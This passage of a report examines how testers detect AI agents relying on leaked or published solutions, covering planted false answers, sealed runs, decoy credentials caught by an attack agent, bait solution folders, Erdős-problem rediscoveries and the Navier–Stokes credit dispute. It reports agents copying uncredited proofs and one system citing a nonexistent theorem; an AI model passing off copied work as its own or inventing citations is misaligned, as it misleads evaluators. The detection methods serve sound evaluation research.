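In a second experiment, no single source gave the answer. One question asked who a film is dedicated to. One source identified the person only by a code, and another showed that the code stands for Sam Phillips. The agent combined the two and answered correctly. In SHAM, the second source assigned the code to a different name, and the agent failed.

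Agents still depended on the supplied answer. The success rate under GOLD exceeded that under SHAM by 11.8 points for Llama and 14.6 for Qwen2.5-32B, though with only 36 questions both estimates are imprecise. But the detector no longer worked, giving the higher score to the runs that had benefited from the planted sources only 38 per cent of the time for Llama and 14 per cent for Qwen. Neither page looked like a leak on its own, so Wang and colleagues' detector, which looks for a page with both the question and its answer, would presumably miss such a case too. Comparing success rates under GOLD and SHAM does not require identifying the source first.

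The comparison requires scoring that accepts correct answers in different wording. In a third experiment, the planted source gave the correct answer in other words, such as "Peachtree St." for "Peachtree Street". Qwen2.5-32B then scored 10.5 points lower in GOLD than in CLEAN. Luo and Peng attribute this to the experiment's setup, because the scoring program still compared answers with the original wording, so an agent could copy a correct answer and be marked wrong.

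These experiments show that the method works in a narrow setting. The three models are small and date from 2024. All the questions come from one benchmark, and the main experiment favours short answers, since the accepted ones average about 2.5 words and those that Luo and Peng could not use average 8.2. The four interfaces search the same material and differ only in labels and format, so they are not four independent confirmations. Because the team planted the answers, the results do not show how often agents find leaks on the real web. A current frontier model might be better at spotting a false answer, or more willing to trust a source that looks authoritative.

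### Planting false answers more generally

Testers can plant a false answer in other kinds of task. Suppose a puzzle's answer is a six-digit number, and the tester adds a page with a different six-digit number to the material that the agent's search tool can return. If the agent submits that number, it almost certainly copied it, because an honest mistake would rarely produce the same one. A correct answer would not show this, because it looks the same whether the agent copied it or worked it out. The false answer should not be the result of a likely error, such as forgetting to divide by two, because an agent could reach it without copying.

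An agent that does not submit the false answer may still depend on published solutions. Many tasks are hard to solve but easy to check, so an agent might test the false number it found, reject it and keep searching. With the true number on the page, the same agent would have checked it, accepted it and passed. A tester who only counted false answers in the submissions would miss this, so the tester also needs to compare the success rate with the true answer on the page to the rate with the false one, as AcquaBench does.

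For programs and proofs, a false solution is often useless because the agent can find the error by running the tests or checking the argument. A working solution with arbitrary, distinctive features, such as unusual names or an odd order of steps, is a better choice. If these features appear in the agent's submission but never in its sealed runs, the agent very probably used the planted version. The tester should keep planted material inside the harness, because on the public web it could mislead people, and developers might later train models on it.

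*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a computer security paper, describes decoy systems that offer automated attackers fake passwords and keys. In 55 of 110 valid runs, the value extracted from the output of an attack agent called ARTEX was a planted fake. ARTEX reported the fake as genuine in 30 of these runs, and recorded it but expressed doubt in seven. In the other 18, the fake appeared only in a tool's output and ARTEX never recorded it. A tester who searched whole transcripts for planted values would therefore count many cases in which the agent did nothing with them.

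ARTEX sometimes noticed the deception. In ten runs, it called an item a decoy or trap in its report, though in five of those it still reported another planted value as genuine. More capable agents will probably notice more often. An agent that suspects a trap may become more careful for the rest of the run, which makes its behaviour weaker evidence of what it would do with an ordinary web page.

Testers can also plant a correct solution as bait. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds a hidden solution to each of 89 command-line tasks, in a folder the agent has no legitimate reason to open. A program can then record whether the agent opened it, which measures exposure more reliably than having a judge read transcripts. However, this method cannot show whether the agent needed the solution, and it misses agents that find an answer some other way.

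### What else a seal removes

Blocking web access to hide a solution also blocks manuals, research papers and discussions of similar problems, so a lower score may reflect the loss of legitimate help. When Wang and colleagues turned off web search for Tongyi Deep Research, its accuracy on MedXpertQA fell from 40.6 to 28.5 per cent. With search on, the agent had retrieved an explicit answer for only 23 of the 2,450 questions, which could account for at most about one of the 12 lost percentage points. Weaker leaks may have contributed, but most of the fall probably came from losing the ability to do ordinary research.

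Coding tasks can lose information too, because some bug reports link to web pages or images that explain the problem. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* acknowledges that blocking the web may hide this context, but treats leaks as the more serious risk. A tester can reduce the loss by supplying saved copies of the linked material with the task, after checking that they do not contain the fix. Cursor's list of approved package registries serves a similar purpose. Dan and colleagues added missing facts to some instructions, such as the exact version of a component or the lack of a network connection.

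The tester can also measure this problem by looking separately at tasks that the agent first solved without retrieving a solution. If the sealed score on those tasks also falls by more than chance would explain, the seal has probably removed something legitimate. In Cursor's study, this group would be the 236 successes that the auditor judged to be derived. Cursor did not publish how many of them the agent solved again under the seal, so some of the 14-point fall may be due to the loss of legitimate help.

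### Variation between runs

Agents often give different results on repeated attempts at the same task, so one sealed failure is weak evidence that the agent needed the published solution. An agent that can solve a task without the solution 70 per cent of the time will fail a single sealed run 30 per cent of the time. It will fail three in a row less than 3 per cent of the time. But even ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26 per cent. One sealed success is more informative because, if the seal held and the pass was genuine, it shows that the agent can reach the result without access to the solution during the run.

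The overall score can hide much of this variation. Dan and colleagues ran the model GLM-5.3 on 642 sealed tasks in two harnesses. The totals differed by only one task, but 12 tasks passed only in one harness and 11 only in the other. A tester comparing the runs task by task could mistake the 12 for tasks where the model depended on a solution, although nobody had removed one.

Selecting tasks by their first result makes this worse. An agent that never copies and has an 80 per cent chance of solving each of 100 tasks will pass about 80 of them. If the tester reruns only those 80 in a sealed environment, about 16 will fail by chance and look like false solves. The tester can avoid this by also repeating the tasks several times in the original environment and comparing the two success rates.

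### Recall in sealed runs

Neither method removes what the model learned in training. Dan and colleagues say their protocol stops retrieval but not memorisation. Under that protocol, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 per cent of the revised benchmark, so it did not need to fetch the fixes, but we can't tell from this result how many it worked out and how many it remembered. The same is true of the three quarters of looked-up tasks that Opus 4.8 Max could apparently solve without the lookup.

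AcquaBench has the same limitation. An agent that firmly remembers an answer gives it in CLEAN, GOLD and SHAM alike, so all the differences are zero. Luo and Peng therefore treat the CLEAN score as a mixture of ordinary problem solving and knowledge from training. A zero difference means that the agent did not depend on the supplied answer, but it may still have depended entirely on a memorised one.

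To rule out both lookup and recall, a tester has to combine a sealed environment with one of the tests for recall. The cleanest combination is a sealed run on a task whose solution first appeared after the model's training data ends. The tester can disguise an older task before sealing the environment, but the result will be harder to interpret.

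## Open problems and the risk of an overlooked solution

Sealed runs and new tasks are both ways to keep an existing solution away from the agent. With an unsolved problem, neither seems necessary. The argument goes:

1. Nobody has solved the problem, so there is no solution.
2. An agent cannot look up or remember a solution that does not exist.
3. A correct result from the agent is therefore independent.

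Adamczewski and Bloom say in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a 2026 benchmark of open problems, that an open problem has no complete solution in the literature for a model to reproduce. A paper can still contain most of a solution. It is also hard to be sure that the literature contains no complete solution, since nobody can search everything that mathematicians have written. Usually people know only that they have looked and found nothing.

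### What "open" means on the Erdős site

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, launched a website in 2023 to collect the questions that Paul Erdős had posed in more than a thousand papers. According to a description quoted by Feng and colleagues, "open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. The label can therefore change without any new mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and people had solved some of them years earlier.

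OpenAI's October 2025 announcement came from a search for such cases. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Mehtaab Sawhney, then a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 looked too easy to be unsolved. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then found existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

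These were apparently the ten problems that Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, credited GPT-5 with solving. He wrongly took the site's label to mean that nobody had solved them. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Weil deleted the post. The searches were still useful, since a paper that solves an Erdős problem without mentioning Erdős is very hard to find.

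In that case the model had supplied references, so it was easy to tell where the solutions came from. This is harder when an agent presents a proof as its own and someone later finds the same result in an old paper.

### Aletheia's thirteen results

Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia produced both kinds of result when it worked through the site's 700 open problems in December 2025. Feng and colleagues published the study in January 2026 and revised it in February. The revised version sorts the 13 useful answers into four classes.

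| Class | Meaning | Count | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Aletheia found the first correct solution, as far as the team knows | 2 | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | It found the first correct solution to one part of the problem | 2 | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | It produced a solution, and people later found one in the literature | 4 | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Literature identification | It pointed to an existing solution | 5 | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

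The team at one point counted nine new results, but the number fell to four as the team and outside experts found earlier work. None of the reductions came from a mathematical error.

The last change concerned problem 935, which is about repeated prime factors in products of consecutive whole numbers. The January version listed Aletheia's answer to one of the problem's three questions as a new partial solution. Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, then noticed that the question was almost identical to part of problem 367. He had posted the same construction on that problem's page on 20 November 2025, about two weeks before Aletheia's run. Feng and colleagues reclassified the result as a rediscovery.

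The correction made the result less novel, but there is unusually good evidence that Aletheia did not copy this particular solution. Its logs show that it did not open the page, and van Doorn's comment is newer than the model's training data. Aletheia could still have put the argument together from standard material, since Feng and colleagues describe it as well known to experts and about as hard as a graduate exercise.

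Problem 1089 is more suspicious. It asks how many points in a high-dimensional space guarantee a given number of different distances. The team's experts eventually found the answer in a remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realised they were answering Erdős. Aletheia never opened that paper, but its reasoning repeatedly mentions the sequel, which has nearly the same title and authors. Feng and colleagues class the result as an independent rediscovery under their rule, but consider it a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism" from training.

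Rediscovery can also be hard to tell from literature identification. On problem 333, Aletheia went through the argument of a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman and cited the paper only in its last line. Without that line, the answer would have looked like a rediscovery. The distinction can disappear in press accounts. Scientific American credits Google's Gemini, the model behind Aletheia, with finding the 1981 remark that answers problem 1089, although the study says that people found it.

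### Why the solutions so often turn out to be old

Nine of Aletheia's 13 results had an earlier solution, a much higher share than one would expect from the list as a whole. Feng and colleagues' explanation is that the problems Aletheia could solve were open because they were obscure, not because they were hard. The solutions are so simple that they would have attracted little attention if a person had found them, so a mathematician could easily have published one in passing.

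An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a site lists 1,000 open problems, and 50 of them have overlooked solutions. Those 50 are mostly easy, so an agent solves half of them, or 25. It solves only 1 per cent of the other 950, or about ten. Even if the agent copied nothing, an overlooked solution exists for 25 of its roughly 35 successes, or about seven in ten, compared with one in 20 of all the listed problems.

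Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts, were trying GPT-5.2 on batches of Erdős problems. On Christmas Day 2025, according to Quanta Magazine, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and said that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first fully autonomous AI solution of an Erdős problem. A few hours later another user pointed to the 1977 paper. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully and admitted that this was the second time he had made the mistake.

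Feng and colleagues still count four results as new, but find it plausible that people had already discovered them and never published them because they seemed unimportant. A model could not have copied a proof that existed only in someone's notes. But they also mention that a result may be implicit in a more general theorem, and a model may well have seen that theorem in training.

Problem 281 shows that an AI proof can remain interesting after an old solution turns up. Neel Somani obtained the proof from GPT-5.2 Pro in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. It then emerged that an obscure theorem of Rogers reduces the problem to a result that Erdős and Harold Davenport published in 1936. Erdős apparently did not know of the theorem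 when he and Ronald Graham posed the problem in 1980.

The answer was therefore decades old, but GPT-5.2 Pro had proved it using ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems that change over time. Tao judged this proof "rather different" from the earlier ones, though he said they might have influenced it. Feng and colleagues still list Problem 281 among the autonomous AI solutions. A different argument is good evidence that the model did not simply reproduce the old one. Still, the discovery of an earlier solution means that the problem was not open and that the agent may have had something to copy. Evaluators then need the transcript and the tests for recall to judge whether it did.

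### From reproduction to recombination

Even a truly open problem may have a near-solution in print. In a 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao spoke of the degree to which prior literature contaminates a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe this as a spectrum that runs from a model reproducing a solution already in the literature towards a model applying or recombining known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research.

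The Erdős results cover much of this range. Aletheia's answer to problem 333 repeats an old paper. Its answer to 652 was new but followed immediately from published results. GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to problems 401, 728 and 729 are a little more original, but Barreto, who worked on them and co-wrote the Aletheia study, stresses that they closely follow earlier human arguments and seem inspired by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. Aletheia's solution to 1051 uses a classical technique but does not appear to derive directly from any earlier proof. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price later got a proof from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt, and that the proof seems to use a method entirely new to its kind of problem.

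Recombining known techniques doesn't disqualify a solve, but experts may disagree about whether an existing paper already contained the full method. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that judging how much of a solution is new can take time, and that even a famously hard problem may be solvable with a small, overlooked change to existing methods.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom tried to make an overlooked solution unlikely by choosing problems that many mathematicians had already worked on. Bloom had criticised using his site as a benchmark because its problems vary so much in difficulty and in how much effort people have put into them. For FrontierMath Erdős, he picked the 65 problems he considered hardest and most interesting from the 652 open in August 2026. A human solution to any of the 65 would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. In the benchmark, they are stated as 68 separate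 conjectures.

For each conjecture, the agent must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agent works offline with a library of 476,000 papers in pure mathematics, none later than 2022, so it can consult the literature roughly as a mathematician would. But it can't reach a forum comment from last month, such as van Doorn's, or a solution announced during the test. Each attempt may cost up to $300 and take up to 72 hours.

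Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings brought Astra's total to five. One of the five was problem 1, where Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture about how tightly whole numbers can be packed if no two subsets may have the same sum. The problem dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open.

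The repeated attempts also give some evidence about recall. By the benchmark's rough count, Astra used three distinct arguments in its six disproofs of problem 74 and three in its four proofs of problem 126. A model that remembered one source would more likely give the same argument each time. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same, but that is weak evidence of recall, since a model may also find the same natural argument twice without remembering a source.

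Adamczewski and Bloom say that a model with a training cutoff before August 2026 cannot have learned a proof of any of the 68 conjectures because nobody knew one then, but a proof that nobody knows about may still be in print. The risk that a model has learned a proof is much smaller here than for an obscure problem, since specialists have spent decades looking for these solutions. That risk will grow as solutions to resolved conjectures enter the training data of later models. Adamczewski and Bloom propose removing those conjectures and comparing models on the rest.

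Low scores on the benchmark may reflect difficulty with Lean as well as with mathematics. An agent may find a correct argument that depends on standard results missing from Lean's library, and would then have to prove those results too. But the strict format leaves little doubt that Astra resolved five of the conjectures.

### First Proof

A project called First Proof instead uses problems that their authors have solved but not published. The organisers know that each problem has a solution of moderate length, and they can compare an AI proof with the human one. They still have to establish that the solution never became public.

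Mathematicians may not know that their own work on a problem is already public. In the first round of *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted while people tried AI systems on them. A partial proof for one question soon turned up online. Martin Hairer had forgotten that it was on his personal website, and a web archive had kept a copy.

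The second round had stricter rules. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system unless it retained no data. They also tried several models on the candidate problems in advance, looking for related literature that could make a technically unsolved problem easy. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model's search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

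The organisers then ran four systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts judged the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
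| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Together, the systems gave passing answers to seven of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey whose authors include nine people behind the UCLA system, points out that no single system scored 70 per cent. The best, ProofCouncil, gave passing answers to six. A technical fault stopped it from answering another problem, which its main underlying model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, solved.

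Problem 2 shows how much a system can take from the literature when the exact solution is unpublished. In a 2025 paper, Richard Schwartz proved how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width, a question open for almost 50 years. For First Proof he posed a variant about a different class of maps, so that a system could not simply quote his theorem but would have to find its own proof or adapt his to the new setting. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his paper would solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

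Three systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places and used his labels B, T, D and H. The UCLA system used the same labels. Neither cited the paper, and ChatGPT cited it only as background. A correct proof doesn't need those letters, so they are strong evidence that the systems drew on the paper, either from training or by fetching it during the run. The systems had no published solution to the exact problem, but most of the difficult work was already in print. Their passes show that they can adapt a known proof, which is useful, but give little evidence of whether they could have found the central idea.

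The result on problem 5, about a randomly driven differential equation, is better evidence of independent work. ProofCouncil used a known technical lemma differently from the human authors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless. The fault on problem 4 was a false citation rather than uncredited borrowing. ChatGPT cited a theorem that was practically the same as the statement it had to prove, but the paper it credited, an earlier one by the problem's author, contains no such theorem. When an AI system says a solution is already in the literature, that claim therefore needs checking too.

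In the third round, published in October 2026, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to First Proof (2026). The reviewers found the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and four of Astra's. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that both systems had web search. Web search would spoil most tests in which a solution exists, but First Proof relies on its solutions being unpublished, so that a search can find only related work. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling these results with the second round's because the problems and the scoring changed.

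### Why a checked proof does not show its origin

Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and the steps before it. It accepts a correct proof whether an agent invented it, remembered it, or translated it from a 1936 paper. Feng and colleagues say that formal verification cannot help detect "subconscious plagiarism".

If the only earlier proof was in ordinary mathematical prose, an agent that produces a Lean version must have filled in many details that the paper left out. But the agent may still have translated the paper's proof rather than discovered one itself.

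The checker must also be given the right statement. The FrontierMath Erdős harness compares the agent's theorem with a trusted copy of the conjecture, rejects any extra assumptions and rechecks the whole proof outside the agent's environment. An agent therefore can't pass by proving something easier than the task. These checks don't establish whether the trusted copy expresses what Erdős meant, so Bloom reviewed the statements that he and Adamczewski had generated automatically. For the others, he chose among existing versions.

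### Famous problems that AI has solved

AI has since solved several famous open problems, so doubts about where a particular solution came from are no reason to doubt that AI can solve such problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so an earlier published counterexample would have been big news, and they are very unlikely to have all overlooked one. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

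In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions that Claude Fable 5 had found. In August, OpenAI published ten more results from Astra. Bloom, who had objected strongly to the October 2025 announcement, called these results "big news", SiliconANGLE reports. He regards the AI solutions to three Erdős problems that were famous in their fields, including the unit distance problem, as a turning point for mathematical research.

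OpenAI followed in October with results on 372 open problems, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed within days in *On mass-produced math*. Ninety of the problems were on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results, but they don't show whether anyone had already solved the problems. Feng and colleagues' literature search took a long time even though it covered only a handful of results. OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 problems. Outsiders can look for earlier solutions to the rest, but they have no record of how the model reached its results.

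## Rumours, unpublished work and shared models

A literature search can't find a proof that exists only in its authors' drafts. But the people who run an agent may have heard about the proof, and the authors may have typed it into an AI tool from the company that makes the agent. An unpublished draft is authorised information only if its authors chose to share it, so an agent that relies on one without their permission has not solved the problem independently.

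### What can leak before publication

An agent or its operators may learn only that someone has a solution. They still have to find every step, so this hardly weakens the claim that the agent produced the proof. It does weaken the claim that the agent would have solved the problem without the earlier work, because its operators might not otherwise have chosen that problem or paid for such a long search. Dated messages can show whether the news arrived before the run began, and the prompts can show whether the operators passed it on to the agent.

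A tip about the general method can save much more work, since a hard problem may have many plausible approaches that lead nowhere. The tip weakens the claim more when the method is unusual and when little work remains once the agent has it. If the method is already in the literature, the agent might have found it without a tip. The transcript can show whether the method came from an operator's prompt, a paper the agent opened, or the agent's own reasoning.

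If a partial draft contains the hardest step, the agent did not find that step independently, however much it added. Access records can show whether anyone opened the draft. Shared notation or mistakes can also point to copying, as Schwartz's labels did in First Proof.

Another user's prompts are the hardest source to trace. Depending on the product and plan, companies may train later models on what users type. Those prompts could contain anything from a passing remark to a complete draft, but a model may retain little of a text it saw once. A tester could check whether the model completes an unpublished lemma in the authors' own words but, as with published repairs, a model that fails this test may still have learned the idea. The best evidence against this kind of leak is a record that the developer kept the prompts out of training, and usually only the developer has that record.

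### The Navier–Stokes dispute

All of these possibilities came up in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A $1 million Millennium Prize Problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced related results with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who presented the Jacobian counterexample. They proved blow-up under a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

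The table combines OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) with Buckmaster's account. His account is reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* and in a blog post by Willison (2026), also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge make their breakthrough after almost a year of work with AI tools, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex | Buckmaster |
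| 22 August | By this date they have a Lean-checked proof for Euler | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and starts its own attempt on all the open ones | OpenAI |
| 5 September | Its agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first ones started | OpenAI |
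| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and contacts the pair | OpenAI |
| 7 September | Buckmaster publishes the pair's results and a statement about OpenAI | Public record |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof | Public record |

OpenAI says its agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours proving blow-up for the unforced Euler equations. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents. Since the Euler work took about 50 of the 88 hours, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes lasted at most about 38 hours.

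### What OpenAI had heard

Both sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing a rumour connected with the pair's work, but disagree about how much it heard. OpenAI says it knew only that someone had reportedly solved two Millennium problems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was curious whether its own model could do the same, according to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and then adopted their method.

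Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that the company had prompted its models with the pair's prompts or proofs. He said its Euler proof used a totally different method from theirs. But Scientific American notes that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method.

That method was unusual. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed it while most researchers were using computer simulations to look for a singularity. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, gives an outline. Write the equation of motion as N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f the outside force. Then add a much finer ripple w to the flow, at the cost of a small extra force g:

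N(u + w) = f + g.

The ripple w should be fairly large while g stays tiny, so N(u + w) − N(u) has to be almost zero. Adding ever finer ripples in this way can produce, in the limit, a flow that blows up while the force remains smooth.

Both teams could have read this outline in published papers, so a similar method is weak evidence that OpenAI took anything from Buckmaster and Alpöge. The outline also leaves most of the work to do. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a force that was not smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, the remaining problem was to make the force smooth, and both AI-assisted teams appear to have solved it. Details of how Buckmaster and Alpöge did so would have helped OpenAI much more than the outline. Before OpenAI's announcement, Tao judged that the pair's variant was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

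Experts can look for a leak by comparing how the two teams made the force smooth. If the proofs share choices in that step that neither the mathematics nor the earlier papers explain, OpenAI probably had more than a rumour. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly.

OpenAI could also have chosen the forced problem without a tip. The official prize problem has four versions, two of which allow an outside force, and the company says it gave all four to its agents. But Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the forced route to the prize a controversial loophole, which may be why a mathematician would be surprised to see another team take it.

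It is also unclear how much people steered the agents. Bubeck told Alpöge that the proof had needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. OpenAI says in its account that people chose the problems, moved agents between them and arranged the exchange of ideas. Bubeck replies that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much to the mathematics. Their lack of expertise is a good reason to think they did not write the proof, but someone without expertise can still pass on the name of a promising method. An anonymous Belgian researcher objects in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that OpenAI's paper lists only "OPENAI" as its author, which makes it impossible to tell who or what supplied the strategy.

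### The prompts to Codex

Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he asked OpenAI employees whether the new model had access to those sessions or had been trained on them. They told him the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used the data and is not accusing anyone.

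OpenAI first wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. On 9 September it went further, telling the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. Awan reports in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) that OpenAI later added this denial to its own account. He concludes there is no basis for saying OpenAI trained on the unpublished proof or copied private research.

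The two months include the August breakthrough, so the denial covers the prompts most likely to have contained the new proof. But the pair had worked together for much longer. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) asked why the denial covered only two months and why OpenAI could not have made it earlier. Buckmaster says that progress was slow for most of the year, so the older prompts may have contained more of the approach than of the final argument. The denial also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, although he describes the sessions as shared.

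OpenAI was still training this model during the attempt and switched its agents to a newer version partway through, so a training cutoff can't settle the matter. The denial therefore depends on OpenAI's records of what it trained the model on.

Outsiders can check the proofs, the earlier papers and the dates of public posts, but not the training data, the cached copy of the internet or what people said in private calls. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, says that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live web access. TNW lists three facts that would settle the question: which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether their data was eligible for training, and whether OpenAI will release its agents' logs. The pair can say which plans they used, but the logs have to come from OpenAI. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts.

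### The proofs of November 2026

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations. They used AI heavily for both proofs and formalised both in Lean, according to Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Navier–Stokes proof starts from a numerical approximation of a flow that repeats its pattern at ever smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies close to the approximation.

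The pair could evidently solve the better-known version of the problem with AI help, but this doesn't show what OpenAI's agents had to work with in September. Experts also can't learn much about copying by comparing this proof with OpenAI's, because Tao describes a strategy quite different from the layered one.

OpenAI announced in September that its agents had proved blow-up for the Euler equations without an outside force, so Buckmaster, Alpöge and Coiculescu had already heard that a solution existed when they finished their proof.

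### Whether a rumour is enough

Willison suggests that just knowing about an unpublished solution might now trigger "millions of dollars in LLM spending to get there first". He compares this with computer security, where Anil Madhavapeddy has argued that a rumour of a bug is enough for someone to find an exploit. In both cases, a program can check whether an attempt has worked, so a company can set thousands of agents to try different ideas without an expert judging each one.

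The Navier–Stokes case partly supports the suggestion. OpenAI confirms that the rumour helped prompt its attempt, which succeeded. But the rumour was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved a Millennium problem. If OpenAI heard only what it says it heard, the rumour gave its agents no mathematical help. It made the search seem worth paying for, and an invented rumour might have done the same.

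The search was expensive but affordable for a large company. Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives mentioned "millions of dollars" to reporters, which fits this estimate.

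But the rumour coincided with a big improvement in OpenAI's model, which the company gives as its other reason for trying. OpenAI might have tested the model on the same problems a few weeks later even without the rumour. The other Millennium problems are not a useful comparison because OpenAI moved agents away from them once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

To measure how much such news helps the agents, testers could give one system a set of open problems, pick half at random, tell the system that someone has solved those, and compare its success rates on the two halves. This would not measure the effect on the people who decide which problems to attempt, and that effect may well be larger.

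### Two cryptography proofs from the same model

Two teams can also reach the same result at almost the same time without hearing that anyone has solved the problem. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes a 2026 case in unclonable encryption, which uses quantum states to encrypt a message so that an attacker can't split the ciphertext into two copies that both reveal the message once the key is known. Earlier schemes were inefficient or needed extra assumptions to be secure.

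Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, both heard the open question at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Ragavan had failed to solve it a couple of years before. This time he gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, checking and redirecting the model after every two hours of work. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, used the same model inside a UCLA system that helps models propose and criticise solutions. The two teams submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart. Ragavan said the idea was only two weeks and a day old.

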